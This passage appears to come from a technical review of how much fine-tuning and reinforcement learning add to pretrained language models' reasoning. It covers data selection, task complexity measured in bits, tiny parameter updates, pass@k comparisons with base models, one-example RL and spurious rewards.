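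In *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce that work by judging each solution from its first 100 tokens, where the writer usually restates the problem and picks out what matters. They add random noise to the pretrained model's weights until its loss on these openings doubles or triples, then measure the noisy model's loss on each one. If the loss is high, the problem is probably difficult.

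To select varied solutions, they measure the loss on each solution's first 1,000 tokens at several points along the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, solutions with similar losses at these points push the weights in similar directions. They then group such solutions and sample across the groups, so that the model isn't trained on the same thing repeatedly. This resembles Je and Raffel's use of agreement between gradients.

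Jin and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using medical and mathematics problems from OpenThoughts. It beat other ways of choosing examples by up to 1.7% in accuracy and processed 91% fewer tokens. The small gain in accuracy fits Sun and colleagues' finding that clever selection makes only a modest difference once the solutions are of decent quality.

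Yu and colleagues are more favourable to small sets. They conclude that fine-tuning for reasoning depends less on quantity than people assume, that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough, and that adding more can sometimes hurt. They also warn that most of the evidence is correlational. For example, a longer solution usually comes with a harder problem, a different structure and perhaps a different teacher, so an apparent benefit of longer solutions may come from one of those differences instead. Comparisons between LIMO and a large dataset have the same problem, because the two differ in much more than size.

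### Small sets and small models

The best results with small sets come from models with at least 32 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the same 800 examples. On AIME 2024, the 3B model scored 2.5%, the 32B model 63.3% and the 72B model 68.3%. The differences were smaller on MATH500, where the 32B model (95.6%) and the 72B model (94.8%) scored about the same. A small set can therefore be enough for a smaller model if the problems are easier.

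Larger models did better with the same examples, so they presumably need fewer to reach a given score. But Ye and colleagues varied model size only at 800 examples, and the number of examples only at 32 billion parameters. They therefore can't say whether more examples would have let the 3-billion-parameter model catch up, or how many it would have needed.

Yu and colleagues report several studies in which weak models struggled to learn from long solutions. Mixing in shorter solutions helps, as does having a medium-sized model learn from the strong teacher and then write simpler solutions for the small model. If a small model can't follow the examples, more examples of the same kind may not help.

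Small models can still learn to reason well from large amounts of suitable data. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the MMFineReason data, which had about two thousand times as many examples as LIMO's training set. Their model outperformed Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from the same family.

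## How much information fine-tuning adds

The number of examples is a crude measure of how much a model learns from fine-tuning. LIMO's 800 solutions contained up to 13 million tokens, while a model might learn almost nothing from a much larger set if it could already predict most of the data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count bits instead. They restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as a claim about how short a program can be when it can use a pretrained model.

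### Task complexity

They define a task as a set of inputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring answers. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The *task complexity* at score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

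A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand English, plan the steps and carry them out. It could be far shorter if a language model did most of that work. The *conditional* task complexity therefore lets the program use a model's weights θ for free:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

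The information a model contains about a task is the task's unconditional complexity minus its complexity conditional on the model. If the shortest program for the task is 10 billion bits long without the model and 10,000 bits long with it, the model supplies all but a millionth of the information.

A model is *(b, δ)-adaptable* to a task if some program of at most *b* bits can reach a score of δ using the model. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

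Task complexity generalises Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No algorithm can compute either in general, but the length of any program that reaches the target score is an upper bound on the task's complexity.

### Three kinds of program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues write their programs in Python. They measure a program's length as the size of its script plus the size of any file it loads, excluding Python libraries.

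Some of the programs store compressed training examples. Such a program decompresses the examples one batch at a time, trains the model on each batch, and then answers the test questions with the fine-tuned model. The compression uses the model's own predictions, so the number of bits each token takes up is the model's loss on it, converted from nats to bits. A larger model usually predicts the same examples better, so they take up less space and the program is shorter even if the number of examples stays the same.

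Other programs store the trained parameters of a LoRA adapter, at 16 bits each. In one variant, the precision of the stored parameters is also learned during training. The rest store a compressed prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. The prompt contains examples and sometimes, as in URIAL, an explanation of the task.

### About 500 bytes for school mathematics

The models were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo 3 (7 billion and 32 billion), all taken from the end of their first stage of pretraining. Without adaptation, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. A 4,358-bit program, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

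Most of those 4,358 bits are code. The script for a prompt program takes up 3,704 bits without the prompt. Most of the shortest programs are prompt programs, and if this one is too, its prompt takes up only about 650 bits, or 82 bytes.

The models needed much longer programs to reach their best scores. On GSM8K, these were the best results from the pretrained models:

| Model | Best score | Program length |
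| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 3B | 58.4% | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.6% | 5 × 10⁶ bits (0.6 megabytes) |
| Olmo 3 32B | about 78% | 1.2 × 10⁶ bits (0.15 megabytes) |

The 32-billion-parameter model beats the best scores of both smaller models with its 4,358-bit program. On this task, it needs over a thousand times fewer bits to pass 67.6% than Olmo 3 7B, which is from the same family. It also has less to gain after that, since a program 275 times longer adds only about 6 points. On IFEval, which tests precise instruction following, all three models levelled off at slightly more than 10⁷ bits, so size made little difference to the saturation point.

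The figure of 6.2 gigabytes is probably far too high. It is the size of all of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the program stores a complete fine-tuned model. The researchers fine-tuned that model on MetaMath, a set of 395,000 problems that compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the same training run would be more than a thousand times shorter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the same argument against an earlier method, which stores the changes to a fine-tuned model at one bit per weight. There is therefore much better evidence that pretrained models need megabytes than that they need gigabytes.

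### What post-training changes

With a program of 10⁵ bits, the pretrained models still score far below their best. In the same measurements after post-training, making the program longer than about 10⁴ bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, has little effect on the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes a high score possible, and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to get it.

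This comparison calls for caution because the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for its two main tasks, GSM8K and IFEval. A model that has already trained on a task's examples needs less information about it. To account for this overlap, the researchers repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. They present these results only as curves and draw no separate conclusion from them, so the stated size of the effect still comes from GSM8K and IFEval.

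The finished models had also been through midtraining, which for SmolLM3 used 3.2 trillion tokens. The comparison therefore combines the effects of midtraining and post-training.

The best scores rose as well. SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. If later training only made existing abilities easier to reach, some program should have got the pretrained model to 82.8%, but the researchers found none, even among programs of several gigabytes. They may have missed one, since they can't prove that no such program exists. But the result fits at least as well with the view that the later stages taught the model something new.

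### The reply on saturation

Raghavendra and colleagues argued against the hypothesis because accuracy keeps rising over thousands of fine-tuning examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that a good score on a task may require little information, however much a very high score requires. They therefore include the target score in their definition, so the hypothesis requires only that a short program does well, though a longer one may do better.

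This is a fair answer to the claim that rising curves refute the hypothesis, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a supporter and a critic can accept every measurement and still disagree. The researchers see no principled way to choose a maximum program length or a minimum score, so they report the whole trade-off instead of setting a threshold. The hypothesis holds for the pretrained Olmo 3 32B if the limit is 10,000 bits and the target is 70% on GSM8K, but they found no program of any length that reaches 80%.

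They also don't estimate how long a program would need to be without a model. It seems safe to assume that school mathematics would take a very long one, but the definition depends on this assumption.

A more basic problem is that a short program can contain new knowledge. Suppose that each of a hundred questions about recent events has a thousand plausible answers. Picking the right answer takes 10 bits per question, or 1,000 bits in total, plus a few thousand more to record which answer goes with which question. A program of about a kilobyte could therefore add a hundred facts that were not in the pretraining data. Zhou and colleagues said that alignment teaches format, but the new definition doesn't test that claim, because it measures how much information a model lacks without distinguishing format from knowledge.

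### The cost of finding the program

Task complexity measures the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their adapters on the full datasets but counted only the size of the adapters. A team with 50 examples may not be able to find the same program, even if it is short.

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) adapted models by making up to 5,000 copies of each, with small random changes to all the weights. It tested every copy on the training questions and combined the answers of the best 50 by vote. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning that used the same training compute.

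A computer generates each random change from a number called a seed, so a program only has to store the seeds. Specifying one of 5,000 seeds takes about 12 bits, and specifying 50 takes at most about 610 bits, although finding those 50 took 5,000 rounds of testing.

Gan and Isola also measured what share of random changes to a model improve its accuracy by a given margin. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this share rises steadily with size. Specifying a helpful change takes about 10 bits if one in a thousand helps, but only 3 to 4 bits if one in ten does, so useful changes to larger models are both easier to find and shorter to describe. Gan and Isola caution that part of the improvement is in formatting, and some of the methods they compared against gave a single answer instead of taking a vote.

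### Changing only the output layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines "superficial" by where in the network a change occurs. A transformer's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and one last layer turns that list into a score for every possible next token. The paper counts a change as superficial if modifying this output layer alone can achieve it. Any other change counts as deep, because it alters how the model relates tokens to one another.

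One experiment trained only the output layer of Llama-2 base models to match the probabilities of the official chat models. Copying the chat models, instead of training on new answers, was meant to capture only what alignment had added.

| Test | 7B base | 7B, new output layer | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B, new output layer | 13B chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics, correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
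| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful requests, worst harm rating | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On these tests, the new output layer provides all of the improvement in safety and toxicity. It provides 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but only 58% in mathematics. The share in mathematics is smaller in other model families, about 25% for Mistral and 38% for Qwen.

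A new output layer can improve the model's mathematics because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. If the new layer makes the model open with "To find the total cost", the frozen layers continue with a step-by-step solution. In one problem about a bakery, the adapted model set out every step correctly but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the right total, $694.

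The stylistic change also carries over between models. Chen and colleagues trained a simple map from the 7-billion-parameter model's token scores to the changes that alignment makes in them. When they attached this map to the 13-billion-parameter base model, its mathematics score rose from 6.6% to 16.8% and its TruthfulQA score from 23% to 55%. Attaching it to a chat model whose safety training they had undone by fine-tuning cut the share of harmful requests that got the worst rating from 96% to 8%.

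Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can extract. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were long and still scored worse than shorter programs of other kinds. The output layer is also large, with about 131 million weights (260 megabytes) in Llama-2 7B.

Chen and colleagues count even a huge change to the last layer as superficial and even a tiny change to the earlier layers as deep, so the two definitions can disagree in both directions. Their test is arguably more informative about what alignment teaches, because it separates laying out a solution from calculating the total. But failing it doesn't show that the base model lacked an ability. The chat model may do better because a few small changes in its middle layers make it use arithmetic that the base model had already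 learned.

### Intrinsic dimension

Researchers had found that such small changes can be enough well before the hypothesis had a name. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many numbers one really has to adjust when fine-tuning a model with hundreds of millions of weights. They fixed the pretrained weights θ₀ and a random projection *P*, and trained only a short list of *d* numbers, *v*:

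$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(v)$$

The projection spreads these few numbers across all the weights. If *d* is 200, training can move the model in only 200 randomly chosen directions out of hundreds of millions. The *intrinsic dimension* is the smallest *d* at which training reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning.

The models they used, BERT and RoBERTa, learn in pretraining to fill in missing words. The two tasks in the table are deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training pairs, and the same for two questions, with about 363,000:

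| Model | Sentence pairs | Question pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

In both families, the larger model needs fewer dimensions. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same trend on the sentence pairs across models from eight families. The models differ in pretraining as well as size, and the researchers lacked the resources for the ideal experiment, which would have varied size alone. They pretrained one RoBERTa-Base model themselves and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept falling throughout pretraining, although the pretraining didn't include the tasks' data.

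"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" interprets the intrinsic dimension as the length of the task's description, given the pretrained model. At 32 bits each, the 207 numbers for RoBERTa-Large take up 828 bytes. Conditional task complexity, a similar idea, came several years later.

The 90% threshold is easier to reach than it sounds. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy on a yes-or-no question, the target is 76.5%. Guessing already gives 50%, so the small update has to provide 26.5 of the 35 points that fine-tuning adds, or about three quarters. On the other hand, random directions are an inefficient choice, so the true number needed is probably lower.

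### Learning to reason with 13 numbers

For generative models, the numbers are even smaller. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that the smallest ordinary LoRA for Llama 3 8B still trains about 3 million numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds a change Δ*W* to each weight matrix *W*:

$$\Delta W = U \Sigma M V^{\top}, \quad \text{where } M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

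*U*, Σ and *V* describe the directions in which the original matrix acts most strongly. The *P*s are fixed random matrices that mix these directions, and training changes only the numbers *v*. Every matrix in the network can share the same *v*s, so the whole network can have as few as one trained number.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K after RL with only 13 trained parameters (26 bytes), and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT uses up capacity by making the model imitate every token of a solution, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right. In RL, the useful signal is just whether each answer was right. Three passes through GSM8K's 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, give 90,000 right-or-wrong results, which carry at most 90,000 bits. The 13 trained parameters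 hold only 208 bits.

How much the 13 numbers added is less clear. Morris and colleagues give the starting model's accuracy as 76% in their text but 88.2% in their table of results, where 13 numbers take it to 91.8%. The gain on GSM8K could therefore be 15 points or less than 4. The average over six mathematics tests is a better guide because the harder ones leave more room to improve:

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
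| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32.7% | 0 | 40.3% |
| 16 | 37.1% | 13 | 50.1% |
| 252 | 45.0% | 196 | 53.2% |
| 504 | 46.1% | 392 | 54.4% |
| All | 48.0% | All | 55.2% |

Training only 13 numbers gives the larger model about two thirds of the benefit of training every weight, while training 16 gives the smaller model less than a third. The larger model needs 196 numbers to get nearly 90% of the benefit, and the smaller one needs 504. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models consistently needed fewer numbers to come within 5% of full training.

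Alibaba had already post-trained all of these models, so the 13 numbers adjust a finished assistant. A mathematics version of the 7-billion-parameter model, which lacks the "Instruct" label, got only 29% of the full benefit from 196 numbers. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to do equally well, and Morris and colleagues say Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They suggest that the models already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change their style, for instance by writing longer answers. That is plausible, since 26 bytes can't hold much mathematics.

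The same pattern appears with another method and outside mathematics. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. These results held across several domains, model families and model sizes.

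### Parameters, bits and examples

People often cite few parameters, few bits and few examples as if they were the same finding, but a fine-tuning run can be small by one measure and large by another:

| Fine-tuning run | Examples | Numbers trained | Bits stored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, school mathematics | 7,500 | 13 | 208 |
| RoBERTa-Large, sentence pairs | 3,700 | 207 | 6,600 |
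| SmolLM3, MetaMath | 395,000 | 3 billion | 30 million |

The 395,000 MetaMath problems average only about 76 bits each because the model can predict most of their text. LIMO's solutions are much longer. If we assume, for illustration, that each token takes one bit, LIMO's 800 examples could take up to 13 million bits, nearly half as much as all of MetaMath.

Estimating information from the number of parameters also requires knowing how precisely they are stored and how well training uses them. A parameter stored as a 16-bit number takes up 16 bits of memory, but Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Physics of Language Models* that language models hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

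Even the bits in a dataset aren't what the model learns from it, since much of any text is wording that nobody could predict. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to subtract this part. They take the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, ℓᵢ, and subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples:

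$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Suppose the losses on four examples are 9, 5, 4 and 4 bits, and the finished model's loss on new examples is 4. Storing the examples takes 22 bits. Subtracting 4 from each loss shows that the model has learned 5 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 6 bits that help with new examples. With random labels the loss never falls, so the expected total is zero for any number of examples. This total is easier to compute than task complexity, but it depends on the training method.

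Donoway and colleagues use the amount of information fine-tuning adds to distinguish elicitation from teaching. A single example may be enough to show a model which of several responses it can already give is wanted, but if a task requires many separate pieces of knowledge, the model has to see them all. *Bits That Count* (2026) tests this on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to do comparably well, and sometimes a single example was enough to achieve much of a model's best performance. Fine-tuning can do either, so the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for some combinations of model and task but not others.

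There is one firm link between bits and examples. Aghajanyan and colleagues draw on a family of results showing that a model with a short description can't overfit much. In a simple version, if one picks a program of *b* bits because it does well on *n* independent examples, then with 95% confidence

$$\text{true accuracy} \ge \text{accuracy on the examples} - \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + 3}{2n}}$$

For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, the last term is 0.10, so accuracy should be at most 10 points lower on new problems than on the training problems. This assumes that the starting model hadn't already seen the problems, which is doubtful for Qwen. With half as many bits, about half as many examples give the same guarantee. So if a larger model can do a task with a shorter program, it needs fewer examples to choose that program with the same guarantee. The guarantee doesn't set a minimum number of examples,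 and ordinary fine-tuning, which changes billions of weights, doesn't search for the shortest program.

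## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only selects them

Supervised fine-tuning can only teach what someone has put into the examples. In reinforcement learning (RL) with automatically checked answers, the model writes its own attempts without being shown a solution, and a program marks them. Game-playing systems trained by trial and error have found strategies that no person taught them, and many researchers expected language models to do the same. But a model that is trained only on its own answers may just be learning which of them to repeat.

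### Practising on its own answers

GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the studies below, compares the model's answers to a problem with one another. Each answer earns a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its weight in training is its *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

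RL therefore needs an occasional success to start from. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one right answer in about 8% of its groups of eight attempts. A model that solves it once in a million attempts would need about 125,000 groups on average to get its first right answer.

Imitation can directly raise the probability of a step in a teacher's solution that the student would almost never have written. RL can reinforce such a step only if the model samples it. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so RL could in principle find any solution, but very unlikely ones take too many samples to find in practice. The range of problems RL can learn from may also grow during training, because a model that has learned from easier problems may start to succeed occasionally at harder ones.

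### What pass@k measures

Researchers try to separate new abilities from more reliable old ones with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In practice *p* is unknown, so researchers sample *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random *k* of them include a correct one:

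$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 10 answers to a problem are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. A test's score is the average over its problems.

In an invented test, a model solves three problems 60%, 5% and 1% of the time before RL. After RL, it solves the first two 95% and 60% of the time and never solves the third.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
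| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before RL | 22% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| After RL | 52% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The average accuracy has more than doubled, but the model can't solve any problem it couldn't solve before. With enough attempts, the untrained model overtakes the trained one because it still has a small chance of solving the third problem.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, it compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with public versions that other researchers had trained by RL directly from the base. The six tests ranged from school problems to AIME 2024. The trained models were ahead at *k* = 1 on every test, but the base models passed them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva,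 a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one at *k* = 128. Two models with especially strong RL training started nearly 30% ahead of their base models, which still overtook them.

The base model could solve almost every AIME problem that the trained model could. When Yue and colleagues ran RL themselves, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily, partly because the trained model's answers were less varied. When they raised the randomness of the trained model's sampling to match the base model's, it did a little better but still worse than the base model.

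They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers. These looked like the answers the base model was most likely to write. That fits well with the view that reinforcement learning only selects abilities the base model already has, though the comparison used only two problems, with 16 answers per problem from each model.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept scoring clearly above its base model as *k* grew. But R1 got its reasoning from RL on a much larger base model, and imitation may have passed on what that larger model already had. The result therefore doesn't quite show that imitation creates abilities and RL can't.

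The results for code and for problems with images followed the same pattern, but RL started from post-trained models rather than base models. One coding comparison started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model and the other from a model already fine-tuned on R1's solutions. These results show that RL added little coverage beyond earlier post-training, but they can't show where the starting models' abilities came from.

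### Lucky guesses and longer training

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and it has many chances to do so when *k* is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would produce the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A model that guesses plausible numbers would do better. Guessing also favours the base model, because its answers are more varied.

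To check whether the base models were just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. On AIME 2024 it had 7, and they judged its solutions sound for 5, unsound for 1 and unclear for 1. The code results are stronger evidence against guessing, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. So guessing doesn't explain away the base models' successes, but it could account for some of their lead on AIME, where one problem changes the score by more than 3 percentage points.

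Another reply is that the RL runs were too short. In the 2025 project ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained for much longer. According to the review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they reported that the range of solvable problems kept expanding on some difficult coding tasks and on tasks unlike the training data, but levelled off on others. This counts against the claim that RL can never extend the range of problems a base model can solve. It is also compatible with the results of Yue and colleagues, who mostly used standard mathematics and coding problems, which pretraining covers heavily.

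### A few decisions per answer

If RL only selects, comparing a model before and after training should show what it selects. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 times per answer, and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

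The trained model opens its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that one word recovered 35% of the gain, which is hard to explain except as eliciting an ability the base model already had. Most of the rest came from later token choices. Inserting the base model's own top-ranked token where the two models disagreed recovered much less, so the gain depended on the trained model's specific choice of token.

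The results also count against a simple version of the selection view, in which RL only concentrates a model on the answers to which it already gives the highest probability. If that were so, sampling that strongly favours probable answers would have the same effect without training. On MATH-500, such sampling raised the base model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%. On AIME, the sampling method brought no consistent gain, though it worked poorly on long answers and more of them ended without a result. RL seems to use information about which answers are right to promote choices that the base model would not have favoured.

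It is hard to say whether 250 such choices amount to a skill. Hewitt and colleagues raised this difficulty with their chess engines, where a few changed moves can account for most of the expertise. The base model wrote the other 96% of the text, including most of the working, so it clearly contributed a lot. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. RL had therefore made it harder to reach some solutions that the two models could find together.

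### Building new combinations from known skills

Nobody can check what is missing from the pretraining data of Qwen or Llama. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained their own models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of word problems they had generated. Each problem took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, such as working out the number of animals in a zoo. They then used RL on about 200,000 problems from one range of difficulty at a time. They counted an answer as correct only if every step and the result were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

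On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but did not change pass@128, whatever the training range, which matches the result of Yue and colleagues. But after RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, pass@128 improved by up to 42%, both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. RL on much easier or much harder problems did not work reliably. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that the two sides had been testing different levels of difficulty, and that RL extends what a model can do when the training problems are at the limit of its current ability.

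Another of their experiments varied the pretraining data, which covered one setting thoroughly and a second only through two-operation problems. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the data, RL failed to transfer the model's reasoning to it. With 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. In this experiment, RL could extend the model's reasoning to harder problems in the second setting only when pretraining had included enough of the simple ones.

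They also split a fixed compute budget between RL and midtraining, which here meant next-token training on worked problems with 11 to 14 operations. Spending most of the budget on midtraining gave the best pass@1 on problems in that range. On longer problems, which neither stage had included, spending most of it on RL worked better, and a mixture beat RL alone by 10.8%.

RL can fail even when a model has every skill a task requires. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on artificial tasks that combine simple skills. Some versions could perform every skill reliably but didn't improve under RL because they never sampled a complete solution. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations, they sometimes sampled one, and RL then brought substantial gains. The initial failure is the zero-advantage problem from the GRPO formula. This problem also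 explains why midtraining can determine the outcome of RL even when it raises the model's scores only a little.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies RL to versions of a model saved partway through pretraining and finds that it can expand pass@k there too. It did so reliably only when the pretraining mix and model size had given the model enough latent ability.

These experiments are the best evidence that RL can do more than pick from a base model's usual answers, but they don't show that it teaches new steps. A model that gets each operation right half the time will solve an 18-operation problem about four times in a million attempts, so its pass@128 is practically zero. If RL raises its accuracy per operation to 90%, it will solve the problem 15% of the time, and its pass@128 will be close to 100%. By the usual test this is a new ability, even though the model only became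 more reliable at steps it already knew.

### Training on one problem

If RL mostly selects, it might need very few problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, took this as far as it goes. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba had pretrained heavily on mathematics. The scores below are for MATH500 and for the average of six mathematics tests:

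| RL training problems | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

One of the training problems asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model could already do every step except, sometimes, the last, which is to find the cube root of 2,048. The reference answer was also slightly wrong, at 12.8 instead of 12.7. The model is very unlikely to have learned geometry or number theory from this problem, yet its scores improved in every branch of mathematics on the test.

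"One example" does undercount the training, because the number of distinct problems is a poor guide to how much RL training a model has had. At each step the model wrote 1,024 answers to the problem, and its test scores were still rising after more than a thousand steps. Repeating a problem in RL produces new answers and new rewards, whereas repeating an example in SFT only shows the model the same text again. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* finds the same on a larger scale: with the total amount of training fixed, models could go through a smaller set of problems up to 25 times with no significant loss, but overfitted at 100.

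Much of the gain had little to do with mathematics. Before training, the model sometimes repeated a meaningless word after the question and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues also trained it with no reward, using only a loss term that encourages varied outputs, and its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 63.4% after 20 steps. When they trained it with a reference answer so wrong that the model never guessed it, the score reached 64.4%, compared with 74.8% for the original answer in the same set of experiments. So nearly three quarters of the improvement required no information about which answers were right. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain from full datasets to correcting the format as well.

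The effect was much smaller in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from another family, whose average over six tests rose from 17.5% to 19.0% with one problem and to 19.8% with the full set. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from R1 gained 6.9 points from one problem and 10.5 from sixteen, which suggests that variety matters more once a model has made the easy improvements. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the method to physics, chemistry and biology, and reports that training on a single, specially written problem can work better than training on larger datasets.

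### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed the connection between the reward and the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500, with several kinds of reward:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
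| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, so any ability they improved must already have been in the model. But the results depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also gained from most of the faulty rewards, while Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly didn't change or got worse. Training on a single problem also often failed outside the Qwen family.

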